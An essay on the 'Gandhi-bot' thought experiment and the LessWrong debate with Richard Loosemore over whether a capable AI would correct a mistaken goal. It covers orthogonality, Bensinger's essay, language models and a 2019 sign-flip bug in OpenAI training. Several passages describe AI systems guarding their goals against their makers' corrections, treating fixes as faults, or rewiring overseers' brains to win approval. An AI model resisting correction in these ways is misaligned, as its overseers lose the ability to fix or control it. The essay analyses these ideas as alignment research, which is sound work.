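# The Gandhi-bot and the T-800: would a machine's goals change as it became more capable?

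## What does the thought experiment say?

The Gandhi-bot is a thought experiment that a commenter posted on the internet forum LessWrong in early 2014. In it, a robot's makers want a killer but build a pacifist by mistake. The commenter's view was that however clever the robot became, it would not correct the mistake, even once it could notice it. The example is part of a wider dispute over whether a very capable AI would do what its makers meant or only what they programmed.

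In the thought experiment, some engineers try to build a super-capable killer robot. Because of a sign error in the program, the robot is as capable as they planned but peaceful. The commenter calls it Gandhi-bot. Its makers protest, pointing at a village and reminding the robot that it was supposed to kill the people there. According to the commenter, neither their protests nor an upgrade would make it rewrite itself into the killer they ordered. Gandhi-bot would remain "content" with its goals whether it was weak, strong or overwhelmingly powerful.

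Mohandas Gandhi led India's independence movement by non-violent means, so his name is shorthand for an agent that will not kill. He has the same role in a better-known example by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, retold in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, where he refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. The T-800 is the killer machine of the *Terminator* films. In the comment, it stands for what the designers wanted, and becoming a T-800 means adopting their goal.

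In most stories of this kind, the makers mean well and the machine turns out dangerous. Many people find it natural to suppose that such a machine would see that it had gone wrong if it were intelligent enough. Swapping the roles is useful because hardly anyone is inclined to suppose this of a gentle machine when the people correcting it want a massacre.

### Where the comment appeared

The Gandhi-bot appears in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. The comment is in an open thread, where members can raise any topic. According to the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, Scott Garrabrant opened the thread on 25 February 2014 for the week ending 3 March, and it has 356 comments. The Gandhi-bot is not an established, named problem in the literature, though it draws on older and much better-known ideas.

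The commenter was attacking *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper by Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State. Loosemore argued that an AI whose programmed goals clashed with its makers' intentions would detect the contradiction and repair itself. To ridicule this, the commenter imagined a nuclear weapon for gardeners. An ordinary bomb built to "destroy the weed" goes off whether or not the gardener wanted that. On the commenter's reading of Loosemore, a sufficiently intelligent bomb would have doubts, consult its creators and switch itself off, because a built-in instruction to do what its makers mean would outrank the goals they gave it. The commenter saw no reason why intelligence alone would give a machine such an instruction, and offered the Gandhi-bot to show why it wouldn't.

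The commenter rudely put "paper" and "published" in scare quotes. Another member downvoted the comment for this, pointing out that a complete article in a symposium's proceedings does count as a publication. Others complained that the comment misrepresented Loosemore. That complaint has some merit, but the Gandhi-bot passage can be judged separately from Loosemore's views because it contains definite claims about how goals and capability are related.

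### The basic concepts

In this discussion, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to the outcomes it aims for. People are agents, and a chess program is also an agent in a limited sense.

Suppose a woman takes a train to visit her sister. Seeing her sister is something she wants for its own sake, and that makes it a terminal goal. Catching the 9:15 is an instrumental goal: she wants it only because it gets her there, and if a strike stops the trains she forgets about the 9:15 and looks up the buses. An instrumental goal need not have any attraction of its own. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions tax returns. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill them out, but doing so averts the sort of trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. (Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, writes "final goal" where others write "terminal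 goal".)

All sides of the dispute accept that intelligent agents constantly revise their instrumental goals; they disagree about terminal goals. A Gandhi-bot might guard a bridge on Monday, then abandon it on Tuesday because of something it has learned. If it did both so that nobody would die, it would be no closer to becoming a T-800.

A utility function is a way of writing goals down as numbers. It gives each outcome a score, and the agent tries to make the score as high as it can. Since agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to, the usual rule is to weight each possible score by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected utility:

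expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

A navigation program, for example, might define the utility of a journey as minus the number of minutes it takes, so that shorter journeys score higher. The main road takes 30 minutes for certain, which scores −30. The back road takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28. The program recommends the back road. If the programmer left out the minus sign, the scores would be 30 and 28, and the program would recommend the main road because its expected time is longer. The program's arithmetic and map would still be correct. The commenter had this kind of mistake in mind, but in a machine whose errors would have more serious consequences.

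Capability is how well an agent can predict events and bring about the outcomes it aims at. It covers roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", together with the power to act on the plans. Live traffic data would make the navigation program more capable, because it could detect when the back road was jammed. The data would not change the rule that scores a journey by its minutes, so if that rule were missing its minus sign, the program would get better at finding slow roads.

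An agent self-modifies when it changes its own program. A phone does this in a small way when it installs an update, and a smoker does something similar when he wears a nicotine patch to stop wanting cigarettes. A machine that could rewrite its own code might improve its memory or its planning methods, and it might also change its goals. Only a change to its goals would turn a Gandhi-bot into a T-800. To make that change, the robot would have to find the wrong sign in its own utility function and decide to correct it.

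The comment also relies on the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's standard formulation, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any terminal goal. One of his examples is an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

Bostrom added caveats, for instance that a very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal. He also noted that the thesis is about what is possible and does not mean it is easy to give a machine the goal one wants. Accepting the thesis does not settle the dispute with Loosemore. One of his defenders in the thread insisted that Loosemore accepted it too.

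### Four claims in one passage

The commenter ran at least four claims together:

1. Other people's goals, including those of its makers, give an agent no reason to change its own.
2. There is no capability threshold, meaning no level of capability at which the robot's goals would switch to what the makers intended.
3. The more capable an agent is, the better it can guard its goals against change.
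4. All this is true by definition.

Support for one of these is often no support for the next, so each needs a test of its own.

A super-capable Gandhi-bot would presumably know exactly what its makers had wanted, perhaps better than they did. The commenter argued that this knowledge would give it no reason to act, because its programmers' goals are no more its own than those of squirrels or Martians. According to a later reply on the commenter's side, if the makers meant one thing and programmed another, the mistake was theirs. The machine would find nothing to fix, because the goals it was programmed with are the only standard it has.

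This assumes that the robot's own goals don't refer to what its makers want, but they could. The reply-writer's side of the thread accepted that an AI would probably turn out fine if its code told it to make people happy in a way they would approve of beforehand, provided that the instruction survived later rewriting. The makers' wishes would then matter a great deal to the machine, because its own goal would refer to them. So the claim covers only machines whose goals leave their makers out. Much of the disagreement in the thread was about a separate question, whether engineers would build machines like that. The commenter's side thought it very unlikely that the code would leave a word like "happy" open to interpretation. The other side thought the whole attraction of a general intelligence was that its designers could leave such words open instead of having to define them.

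The claim about thresholds goes further than the orthogonality thesis. Under the thesis, a robot at any level of capability could be peaceful. The commenter described a single robot that stays peaceful as it becomes more capable. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, people of any age may vote for any party, but many still change party as they grow older. Bostrom saw this difficulty in the case of minds that can modify themselves, and remarked that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

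According to one reply in the thread, a program clever enough to rewrite itself but not clever enough to do it safely might damage its own goals by accident, much as a person might botch surgery on themselves. If that is right, a Gandhi-bot's goals might not survive its early upgrades, and "at all power levels" is too strong. A more defensible reading is that the robot would not, at any power level, change its goals on purpose merely because it had learned what its makers meant.

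The claim that a machine would guard its goals is a prediction about behaviour, and it predates 2014. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom called the same tendency goal-content integrity. Neither based the prediction only on the observation that other people's goals are not one's own. That observation would not be enough, because an agent might have no reason to change its goals and still be unable to prevent the change.

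Human beings were the thread's example of agents whose goals are poorly protected. Trauma or a broken heart can change what a person cares about, and the brain has little defence against either. A computer can do better with something as simple as a Hamming code, which stores a few check digits alongside the data so that the machine can find and repair a single flipped digit. But the code only restores what was originally stored. The Gandhi-bot had the wrong sign from the start, so protecting its goals this way would preserve the error. If its makers later tried to correct the sign, the robot would treat the correction as a fault.

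The commenter also used the word "tautologically" twice. A tautology is true by the meanings of its words, as in "bachelors are unmarried", but knowing that doesn't tell us whether the man next door is a bachelor. Likewise, if "agent" means something that follows its own goals and no others, someone still has to show that a given machine is an agent in that sense, with a fixed terminal goal. The claim also fits poorly with the one about guarding, since there would be no point in taking precautions against something that the meaning of a word had already ruled out.

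One participant in the thread asked what technical reason there was to expect future AIs to have a separate goal system, and observed that no natural intelligence seems to work that way. The participant's example was Luke Muehlhauser, then a prominent figure in the debate over AI risk, who had once been a Christian but no longer was. Others replied that being a Christian had never been a terminal goal for him, and that something less fundamental had changed. One of them then asked where a person's deepest goals could be found, and conceded that humans, as they now are, might not be capable of having any.

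## Why did Loosemore think a capable AI would correct its own goals?

Loosemore presented his paper in spring 2014 at a Stanford symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He wanted to refute a family of predictions in which people build an AI to be friendly and it ruins them anyway. He thought the machines in these predictions were too self-contradictory to ever become clever enough to be dangerous.

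### The nanny and the smiley faces

The Maverick Nanny in Loosemore's title comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus. Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a similar story by Muehlhauser, in which a machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet Muehlhauser attributed the idea to a superintelligence.

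Loosemore's other main target was a scenario of Yudkowsky's, which he named the Smiley Tiling Berserker. In it, engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and use its output as an AI's measure of human happiness. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network scores them highly. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had objected that an AI able to control the galaxy would almost certainly be able to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore thought this objection quite reasonable.

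Yudkowsky had called it an extremely good idea to add code that compares an AI's plans with what its programmers say they meant. But he worried that an AI whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might get the best score by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that an AI that must ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain.

He has a point, though it depends on how the programmers write the check. A machine told to maximise their approval could raise it by tampering with them, whereas a machine that must get their approval before doing anything would need it for the tampering too. In a longer version of the paper, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) put online in July 2014, Loosemore said the designers need only make a trivial change, ranking efficiency below the check. That seems optimistic, since they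 would still have to define "approval" and "action" for a machine much cleverer than they are.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore blamed all these stories on one picture of how an AI must work, which he called the Canonical Logical AI. This AI's knowledge consists of symbols, each standing for something definite in the world. Rules of logic combine the symbols into statements that have some degree of truth. A separate motivation component stores goals as further statements, breaks them into subgoals and scores possible states of the world with a utility function. The AI then does whatever has the highest expected utility.

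Loosemore thought the storytellers tacitly added a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility to this picture. Under the doctrine, an AI that has reached a conclusion cannot question whether the reasoning behind it was sound, whatever the evidence. This applies even when the conclusion is a cautious one, such as "probably, to degree 0.8".

But a superintelligent machine would know many of its own weaknesses. It would know that abstract concepts have vague edges and that new information can overturn old knowledge. It would also know that its probabilities may be wrong, that an update to its reasoning code can have surprising effects, and that it often has to cut a search short. Loosemore imagined the programmers reminding the nanny of all this and telling it that a design error which sets it against their intentions is a perfect example of such a failure, and that the drip is the result of such an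 error. For the story to work, the nanny has to reply that it doesn't care.

Loosemore asked how a machine could be superintelligent and ignore so large an inconsistency. In the longer version he called this the heart of his argument. He added that if the machine ignores the evidence about the drip, it has presumably ignored evidence many times before, throughout what he called its childhood, and so would never have become superintelligent.

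The weak point is the programmers' speech, which treats errors in the machine's beliefs and errors in its goal as the same thing. When Loosemore posted a version of the paper on LessWrong in 2015, a reader suggested that the doctrine was about infallible values and had little to do with logic. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a certain sample as closely as possible. It can accept that its chemistry, measurements and plans may be wrong, and take advice on all of them. But arguments about true happiness or human rights give it nothing to correct, because its goal concerns only brain chemistry and it has no false belief about what its programmers wanted.

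The same reader, who had long experience of numerical optimisation, recalled a diet that the mathematician George Dantzig tried to compute for himself. The program's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. This was optimal for the problem as Dantzig had stated it, and more computing power would not have revealed that he had stated it badly. Dantzig's wife could laugh at the recipe, but if a machine acts on its answers at once, nobody has a chance to catch the mistake first.

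Another reader noticed that Loosemore used his doctrine in two senses. In the first, the AI did foolish things because it thought them correct, and in the second, it saw that they were foolish but could not stop. Loosemore said that he meant something close to the second, and that the people who had proposed such machines had never made the difference clear. He still expected such an AI to behave incoherently all the time and therefore to remain stupid.

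That would be true of a machine that kept misjudging the world, but the chemistry-minded nanny need not misjudge anything. It could learn medicine and engineering as well as any other machine, since both help with drips. Its makers might well notice alarming habits early and scrap it, but then they would be making the correction, not the machine. Loosemore's chief defender in the 2014 thread expected engineers to do this with a robot that tried to get a university diploma by kidnapping the professor.

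### Swarm relaxation

Loosemore's alternative was a design he called swarm relaxation. It has a large number of small elements, most of which have no definite meaning on their own. Weak constraints connect them, each a preference that other constraints can together override. The elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. A person reading a smudged word does something similar, choosing the word that best fits the letter shapes, the grammar and the topic together, even if one letter looks wrong. Loosemore took the idea from the connectionist research of the 1980s, which led to today's neural networks.

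In such a system the goals would be spread out in the same way as the knowledge. If the AI considered the dopamine drip, the plan would fit the idea that happy people feel pleasure but conflict with nearly everything else the system had learned about happiness, including what people say about it, how they behave when somebody forces them to do things, and the programmers' protests. Because no single line of code defines the drip as good, the many considerations against it would outweigh the one in its favour.

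Loosemore gave a similar example in the 2015 discussion. A critic had asked how an AI would know that manipulating people psychologically counts as forcing them. Loosemore answered that it would need no special rule, because the concept of manipulation involves deliberate deception, deception is connected with harm, and harm conflicts with friendliness.

Engineers already add sanity checks to their programs. Loosemore argued that as these checks become more sophisticated, they take over more of the design until, in a swarm relaxation system, they do all the work. He expected a Canonical Logical AI to recommend this change itself if its makers asked it to help with its redesign. It would do so to avoid instability, and he stressed that it would not need human values for this. As a side effect, the code that checks plans against the designers' intentions would determine the final decision.

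That side effect does not follow from the design. With many constraints working together, an AI can work out that the drip involves force and that force causes harm. But a torturer also knows this, so the knowledge alone does not prevent harm. Someone still has to make the AI count harm against a plan and give the designers' objections more weight than other sounds people make. The critic also doubted that an AI's concept of "giving people a choice" would match ours in every case just because it matched in the examples we had checked.

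Loosemore argued that nobody had built a Canonical Logical AI of human ability, whereas there were about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people. This supports his view that intelligence can work by swarm relaxation, but it is poor evidence that such minds adopt the purposes of whatever made them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a technical agenda in which MIRI observed that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. MIRI acknowledged that natural selection has no real intentions, but the example does show that minds of the kind Loosemore favored can understand the process that produced them and feel no urge to conform to it.

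### The defence in the thread

Loosemore's chief defender in the 2014 thread argued that an AI uses the same abilities to improve its beliefs and to refine its goals. On this view, an AI that takes "make humans happy" to mean tiling the universe with smiley faces has misunderstood human beings. An AI that makes such mistakes will also fail when it tries to improve itself, so it will never take over the world. It could misunderstand its goals and still excel at those other tasks only if its programmers made it selectively stupid.

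He also pointed out that goals stated in words are too vague to act on without interpretation. An instruction to build a hotel doesn't rule out one a few nanometres wide or one tall enough to reach orbit, so an AI must use what it knows about hotels and the people who want them. He saw no reason why the AI would use that knowledge everywhere except in interpreting its most important instruction.

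Later he set the argument out as a proof with four premises:

1. The AI has superhuman intelligence.
2. It wants to optimise its influence on the world, which means forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective means.
3. It is fallible, through damage or limited resources for example.
4. Its behaviour is not completely hard-coded, so that for any terminal goal it can choose among different sets of instrumental goals.

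Loosemore concluded that an AI with the goal of making humans happy would not tile the universe with smiley faces. The goal came from humans and concerns their psychology, and human brains and literature contain ample evidence that this interpretation of it is wrong. A superhuman AI that knew it could be mistaken would have found that evidence, and adopting the wrong interpretation anyway would contradict the second premise.

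The proof fails at the step from finding the evidence to acting on it. The premises imply that the AI would learn what its makers meant by "happy", but not that its goal is to do what they meant. Rationality, as the second premise uses the word, requires true beliefs and effective means, and an AI whose terminal goal is defined by a count of smiley faces can have both. The fourth premise doesn't help, because it lets the AI choose only its instrumental goals. The proof needs a fifth premise, that the AI's terminal goal is to carry out the instruction as its makers meant it. With that premise the conclusion becomes quite plausible, but the machines the critics describe lack that goal.

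The claim about self-improvement has a similar gap. An AI tends to discover a false belief about physics because bridges fall down and rockets miss, and these failures get in its way whatever it wants. But an unintended terminal goal doesn't cause failed predictions, since an AI that tries to make smiley faces gets the smiley faces it expected.

Loosemore's own argument in the thread was better than the proof. He said that any goal put into words is shorthand for so much background that nobody could write it out in full, and that an intelligent AI knows this about the goals it routinely sets itself. For example, if it decided to find every study of malaria, a literal reading might lead it to open every document on Earth and count hoaxes as research. An AI that read all its goals this way would fill its memory with nonsense. He therefore asked his critics why an AI should interpret all its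 other goals sensibly and take only its highest goal literally.

An AI can tell that it has misread a subgoal by checking it against the further goal it serves. If the AI wants the malaria studies in order to design a vaccine, it can see that the hoaxes are no use. But it has nothing to check its highest goal against, because the purpose behind that goal exists only in the minds of its makers, unless they have managed to put it into the machine as well. Loosemore held that logical consistency was part of the AI's architecture and needed no separate goal. Consistency would stop the AI from believing both that people like the drip and that they don't, but the AI could know that they hate it and install it anyway without contradicting itself.

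Towards the end of the same reply, he fully granted his critics' point that such a system would not care about human intentions. He objected only to calling it intelligent, because he thought the rest of its thinking would be crippled too. So the dispute was partly about whether a machine could be indifferent to what its makers meant and still be competent at everything else.

### Was the Gandhi-bot passage fair to Loosemore?

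The defender, who insisted that Loosemore accepted the orthogonality thesis, also said that an AI designed to kill humanity would do so, and would not become a pacifist because of some ambiguity in its instructions. The defender argued that an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to confuse "kill all humans" with "make humans happy" would also be bad at making humans happy.

Loosemore's position differs from moral convergence, the view that sufficiently intelligent agents come to share the correct moral goals. He expected an AI to become faithful to its instructions, whether they were good or bad. The Gandhi-bot's makers wanted a massacre, so a robot of the kind Loosemore described, with its checking code in charge, ought to side with them against the village. The commenter drew this conclusion and found it absurd.

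The commenter's reading is defensible given the paper's wording. The makers who point at the village tell their machine much the same thing as Loosemore's programmers tell the nanny: it has a design error that conflicts with their intentions, so it should stop. Loosemore held that no intelligent machine could dismiss this argument.

The passage is less fair as an account of his whole argument. Loosemore complained in the thread that his critic kept bringing in the goals of outsiders, such as squirrels and Martians. He was discussing AIs whose own highest goal refers to human beings, such as maximising human pleasure, a starting point he took from the people he was criticising. The Gandhi-bot's goal, as the commenter describes it, contains no reference to what its makers want. The error in it is a flipped sign, not a vague phrase that the robot has misread. The example is therefore a good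 test of the claim that a machine must defer to its designers' intention, but a poor test of the claim that it must read its own instructions sensibly.

### The genie that knows

The best-known reply to Loosemore is Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", published in 2013, before Loosemore's paper. Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, quotes an earlier remark by Loosemore that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy.

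Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand us, perhaps better than we understand ourselves. But that understanding would be part of its picture of the world, which is separate from its utility function. Whether the utility function refers to our real wishes depends on what the programmers wrote.

His own addition was that programmers write a seed, a much simpler program that then improves itself into a superintelligence. While they are choosing its goals, no superintelligence exists to explain what they mean. They might try to postpone the problem by telling the seed to discard its first goals and become friendly once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is. But they have to code that instruction too, and describing friendliness correctly in it would mean solving the problem they hoped to hand over to the machine. If their description is slightly wrong, the superintelligence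 will work towards the wrong thing, even though it could by then have written the description correctly.

Bensinger also thought that it was easier to improve intelligence than goodness by trial and error. Events constantly show whether a machine's predictions are correct, and greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It is much harder to set up a test that rewards better and better answers to moral questions. The argument assumes goal preservation, meaning that the grown machine keeps the goals of its seed.

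### Junior and PrimeIntellect

The commenter who had invented the Gandhi-bot conceded that Loosemore would be right about one kind of machine, and illustrated it with a story. An AI called Junior has the goal of making humans happy. Junior isn't very intelligent, and its first idea is dopamine drips. It doesn't know how to provide them, so it puts the project aside and works on becoming more powerful. Eventually it improves itself into PrimeIntellect, which regards its early idea as a mistake and starts making people happy in a way that they themselves would recognise as happiness.

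PrimeIntellect could change course because the drips were never part of its terminal goal. Its makers had left the word "happy" for it to interpret, and its interpretation improved with its intelligence. The defender agreed that Junior had only come to understand its goal, not changed it.

The commenter contrasted this with a machine whose code defines happiness as a certain rate of firing in a certain part of the brain. The machine may learn that people mean something quite different by "happiness", but its test for happiness is fixed and checks only the firing rate, not what the word means.

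A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that "happy" has two possible readings, pleasure and a life that people would approve of. The drip scores 100 on the pleasure reading and 0 on the approval reading. Ordinary help, with people's health and housing for instance, scores 40 and 80. A machine that has to interpret the word can weight each score by the probability that the reading is the one its makers meant:

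score of a plan = sum over readings of (probability of the reading × score of the plan on that reading)

Junior thinks the pleasure reading is 80% likely. The drip scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 and ordinary help scores 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48, so Junior favours the drip. PrimeIntellect has read more and gives the pleasure reading only 5%. The drip scores 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5 and ordinary help scores 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 80 = 78, so it favours help. The formula is the same, and only the probabilities have changed, as beliefs should when an agent learns something. The machine with the fixed test has no such probabilities to revise, so it scores the drip 100 and help 40 however much it learns.

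Even an interpreted goal has a fixed part, the rule that the AI should follow the reading its makers meant. Without that rule, as the commenter noted, PrimeIntellect might settle on whichever reading was easiest to satisfy. The commenter and the defender still disagreed about which sort of machine engineers would build. The commenter expected fixed tests because programs consist of exact instructions. A spell-checker's code, for example, nowhere contains the sentence "correct all spelling mistakes". The defender expected interpreted goals because he thought nobody could hard-code such a test for a general intelligence.

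### Language models and the genie

On this point the defender's forecast has been better so far. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, and people give it tasks in ordinary sentences. Someone who asks for a cheerful birthday message doesn't supply a test for cheerfulness. In this respect, a language model given an instruction is much more like PrimeIntellect than like the machine that measures firing rates.

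*Alignment Is Proven To Be Tractable* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that people can now tell a machine what they mean, and presents this as a break with everything written about AI risk before about 2022. In 2014 Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. A language model learns the word from the many ways people use it. The post acknowledges that the results are brittle and that users can often trick a model out of its good behaviour.

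However, understanding the word was not enough to make the models obliging. The post cites InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on examples of people following instructions. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Size is only a rough measure of capability, but here training a model to follow people's intentions helped more than making it a hundred times larger. This counts against the defender's view that general intelligence brings correct interpretation with it, without a separate goal of interpreting correctly.

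Barnett's argument about GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, bears on whether Bensinger's essay applies to such models. MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that captures human values and to get an AI to pursue it. Barnett argued that they should revise their views. GPT-4 usually did what he intended, even when that differed from his literal instructions, and gave sensible answers about which outcomes were good or bad. He took this as evidence that writing down human values was easier than they had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

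As Barnett summarizes the other side, MIRI's writers replied that they had always expected AI to understand human values and that the hard part was making it care, hence Bensinger's title. Barnett thought the title misled people on this point. The genie in the essay cares too much about the utility function it was given and ignores the intention behind it. One reader of Barnett's post further concluded that an essay about hand-written utility functions doesn't apply to language models, and that "doesn't care" should have been "might not care".

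Bensinger's argument about timing is weaker now. He assumed that useful understanding would arrive only after the programmers had fixed the goals. But language models understood ordinary requests long before they were superintelligent, and their makers can use that understanding while still training them. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to have such command of language so early. His distinction between knowing and caring holds up better, because a model's readiness to follow instructions also comes from training, which can go wrong.

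Versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 provided a harmless example. One user asked week after week for a poem that didn't rhyme and nearly always got rhymes. The model could explain what rhyme was and pick out the rhyming words in its own verses. An older and much weaker model, without the same training on human ratings, produced unrhymed lines at the first attempt. The later training had apparently left ChatGPT with a habit of rhyming that its knowledge of the request did not override. As far as anyone could tell, nobody at OpenAI had wanted that habit. The user reported that newer versions had begun to produce an occasional unrhymed poem.

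Camassa and Shiller (2026) studied such conflicts in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. They built conversations in which a user tells a model to behave in one way, such as answering in a particular language, while a series of ready-made earlier replies sets a different example. The model has been trained to follow instructions, but it is also very good at continuing patterns, and here it can't do both. Models are also limited in how well they interpret text. A survey by Chang and twelve co-authors (2025) lists shortcomings in how models handle long texts and instructions spread over several turns of a conversation. Better interpretation should reduce these failures, but it would not by itself make a model give the instruction priority over the pattern.

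## What does flipping the sign of a goal produce?

Suppose an agent's makers wanted it to have the utility function U, and the program contains −U by mistake. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest expected value of −U, which is the plan with the lowest expected value of U:

plan that maximises expected −U = plan that minimises expected U

When the sign is flipped, a plan with an expected utility of 8 ends up with −8 instead. As with the navigation program that lost its minus sign, the agent's knowledge and skill at finding plans don't change. Only its ranking of plans is reversed, so the plan that ranked last now ranks first.

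This is why the commenter could describe the Gandhi-bot as no less capable than the killer its makers had ordered. But that reasoning holds only for a machine that stores its goal separately from its knowledge and planning, as Loosemore's Canonical Logical AI does. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version of his paper that Loosemore posted on LessWrong, contrasts his own swarm design with this "explicit, single-point-of-failure encoding of goals and motivation". If a programmer reversed one of the weak constraints in a swarm relaxation system, the rest would outweigh it. Reversing them all would probably also wreck the machine's knowledge, which depends on the same kind of constraints, and produce a confused robot that might not be peaceful.

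### A robot with two things to count

Even in a machine with a separate goal, a flipped sign seldom produces a pacifist. Suppose the makers of a military robot choose this utility function:

U = enemies killed − 3 × own soldiers killed

They would give up three enemy deaths to save one of their own men. The robot is near a village that holds twenty enemies, and ten of its own soldiers are with it. It considers four plans:

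| Plan | Enemies killed | Own soldiers killed | U | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the village | 20 | 2 | 14 | −14 |
| Stay in the barracks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone | 20 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Kill its own side | 0 | 10 | −30 | 30 |

The robot attacks the village under U, but under −U it leaves the village alone and kills all ten of its own soldiers, so flipping the sign does not produce a pacifist like Gandhi. Staying in the barracks, the only plan in which nobody dies, ranks second under U and third under −U.

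The flip reverses every part of the goal, including the parts that restrained the original robot. Real designers would want many such restraints. They might subtract points for dead civilians, wasted fuel and damage to the robot, and after a flip the robot would earn points for all three.

A flip does give a pacifist if U counts nothing but killings, since the lowest possible count is zero. If U counts only the robot's own killings, any plan in which it kills no one gets a perfect score, including doing nothing, and the program ranks all such plans equally. If U counts everyone's killings, the robot will try to prevent violence, which is more like Gandhi, though it might do so by locking up the whole population.

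The makers of the two-part robot could also get a pacifist through a smaller mistake, flipping only the sign in front of the enemies killed. The goal then becomes −(enemies killed) − 3 × (own soldiers killed), and staying in the barracks ranks highest. The commenter never specified which sign had flipped, so a charitable reader can suppose it was a flip of this kind.

None of this harms the argument, which needs only some mismatch between the goal in the program and the designers' intention. A robot that kills its own side has such a mismatch. The example loses some of its appeal, though, because readers are not supposed to want the machine to obey its makers, and they may feel differently once it has killed ten of those makers. The commenter could have made the same argument without the sign flip by saying that somebody had loaded the wrong file.

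### The sign bug of 2019

Programmers do make this mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at OpenAI. The researchers wanted a version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by present standards, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Human labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score any continuation. They then adjusted GPT-2 to write text that scored highly.

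A language model that pursues such a score with nothing to restrain it ends up writing gibberish. In one run of this kind the output included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from normal text:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the score from the reward model, π is the probability that the model in training gives the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. β sets how much the penalty counts. If the model in training is much more likely than the original to write a sentence, the logarithm is large and so is the penalty.

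Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Their account is brief and puzzling at first, since a reversed penalty ought to encourage strange text. It makes sense if one flip reversed the whole of R, penalty included, and the other turned the penalty back the right way. The training would then have maximised this:

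R = −r − β × log(π / ρ)

The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. The bug moved this text from the bottom of the scale to the top. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening was.

The paper's mathematics explains why the output stayed fluent. With a working penalty, the best possible model writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). Reversing the score changes this to ρ × e^(−r/β). As an invented example, suppose β is 1 and the original model writes a certain cheerful sentence with probability 0.5 and an explicit one with probability 0.001, and their scores are 2 and −6. After the flip, the cheerful sentence gets a weight of 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.07, and the explicit one gets 0.001 × e^6, or about 0.40. The explicit sentence was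 500 times rarer than the cheerful one and is now about six times as likely. Now suppose a string of gibberish also scores −6, but the original model would write it only once in a quadrillion attempts. The flip multiplies its weight by about 400, but it still practically never appears.

The bug produced whatever the labellers ranked lowest, not sad stories, which are the ordinary opposite of happy ones. In the same way, −U led the two-part robot to the worst treachery on its list. Designers may give little thought to the bottom of their scale because they expect the machine to stay away from it.

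The researchers were asleep while the training ran and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested a mechanism modelled on Toyota's Andon cord that would let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong. The episode confirms that one coding error can reverse a system's goal and leave its competence intact. It doesn't test Loosemore's prediction about much more capable machines, because GPT-2 couldn't inspect the training code and could hardly have understood it.

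### Where is the sign in a finished model?

The sign that flipped in 2019 was in the training program, which used the reward to adjust GPT-2's 774 million parameters. GPT-2 did not use the reward when generating text, and the trained model contained no line of code that gave explicit text a high score.

Watching what a system does is not enough to find the sign either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns what it wants into behaviour. They defined a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If you reverse both the planner and the reward, the two minus signs cancel:

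(−p)(−R) = p(R)

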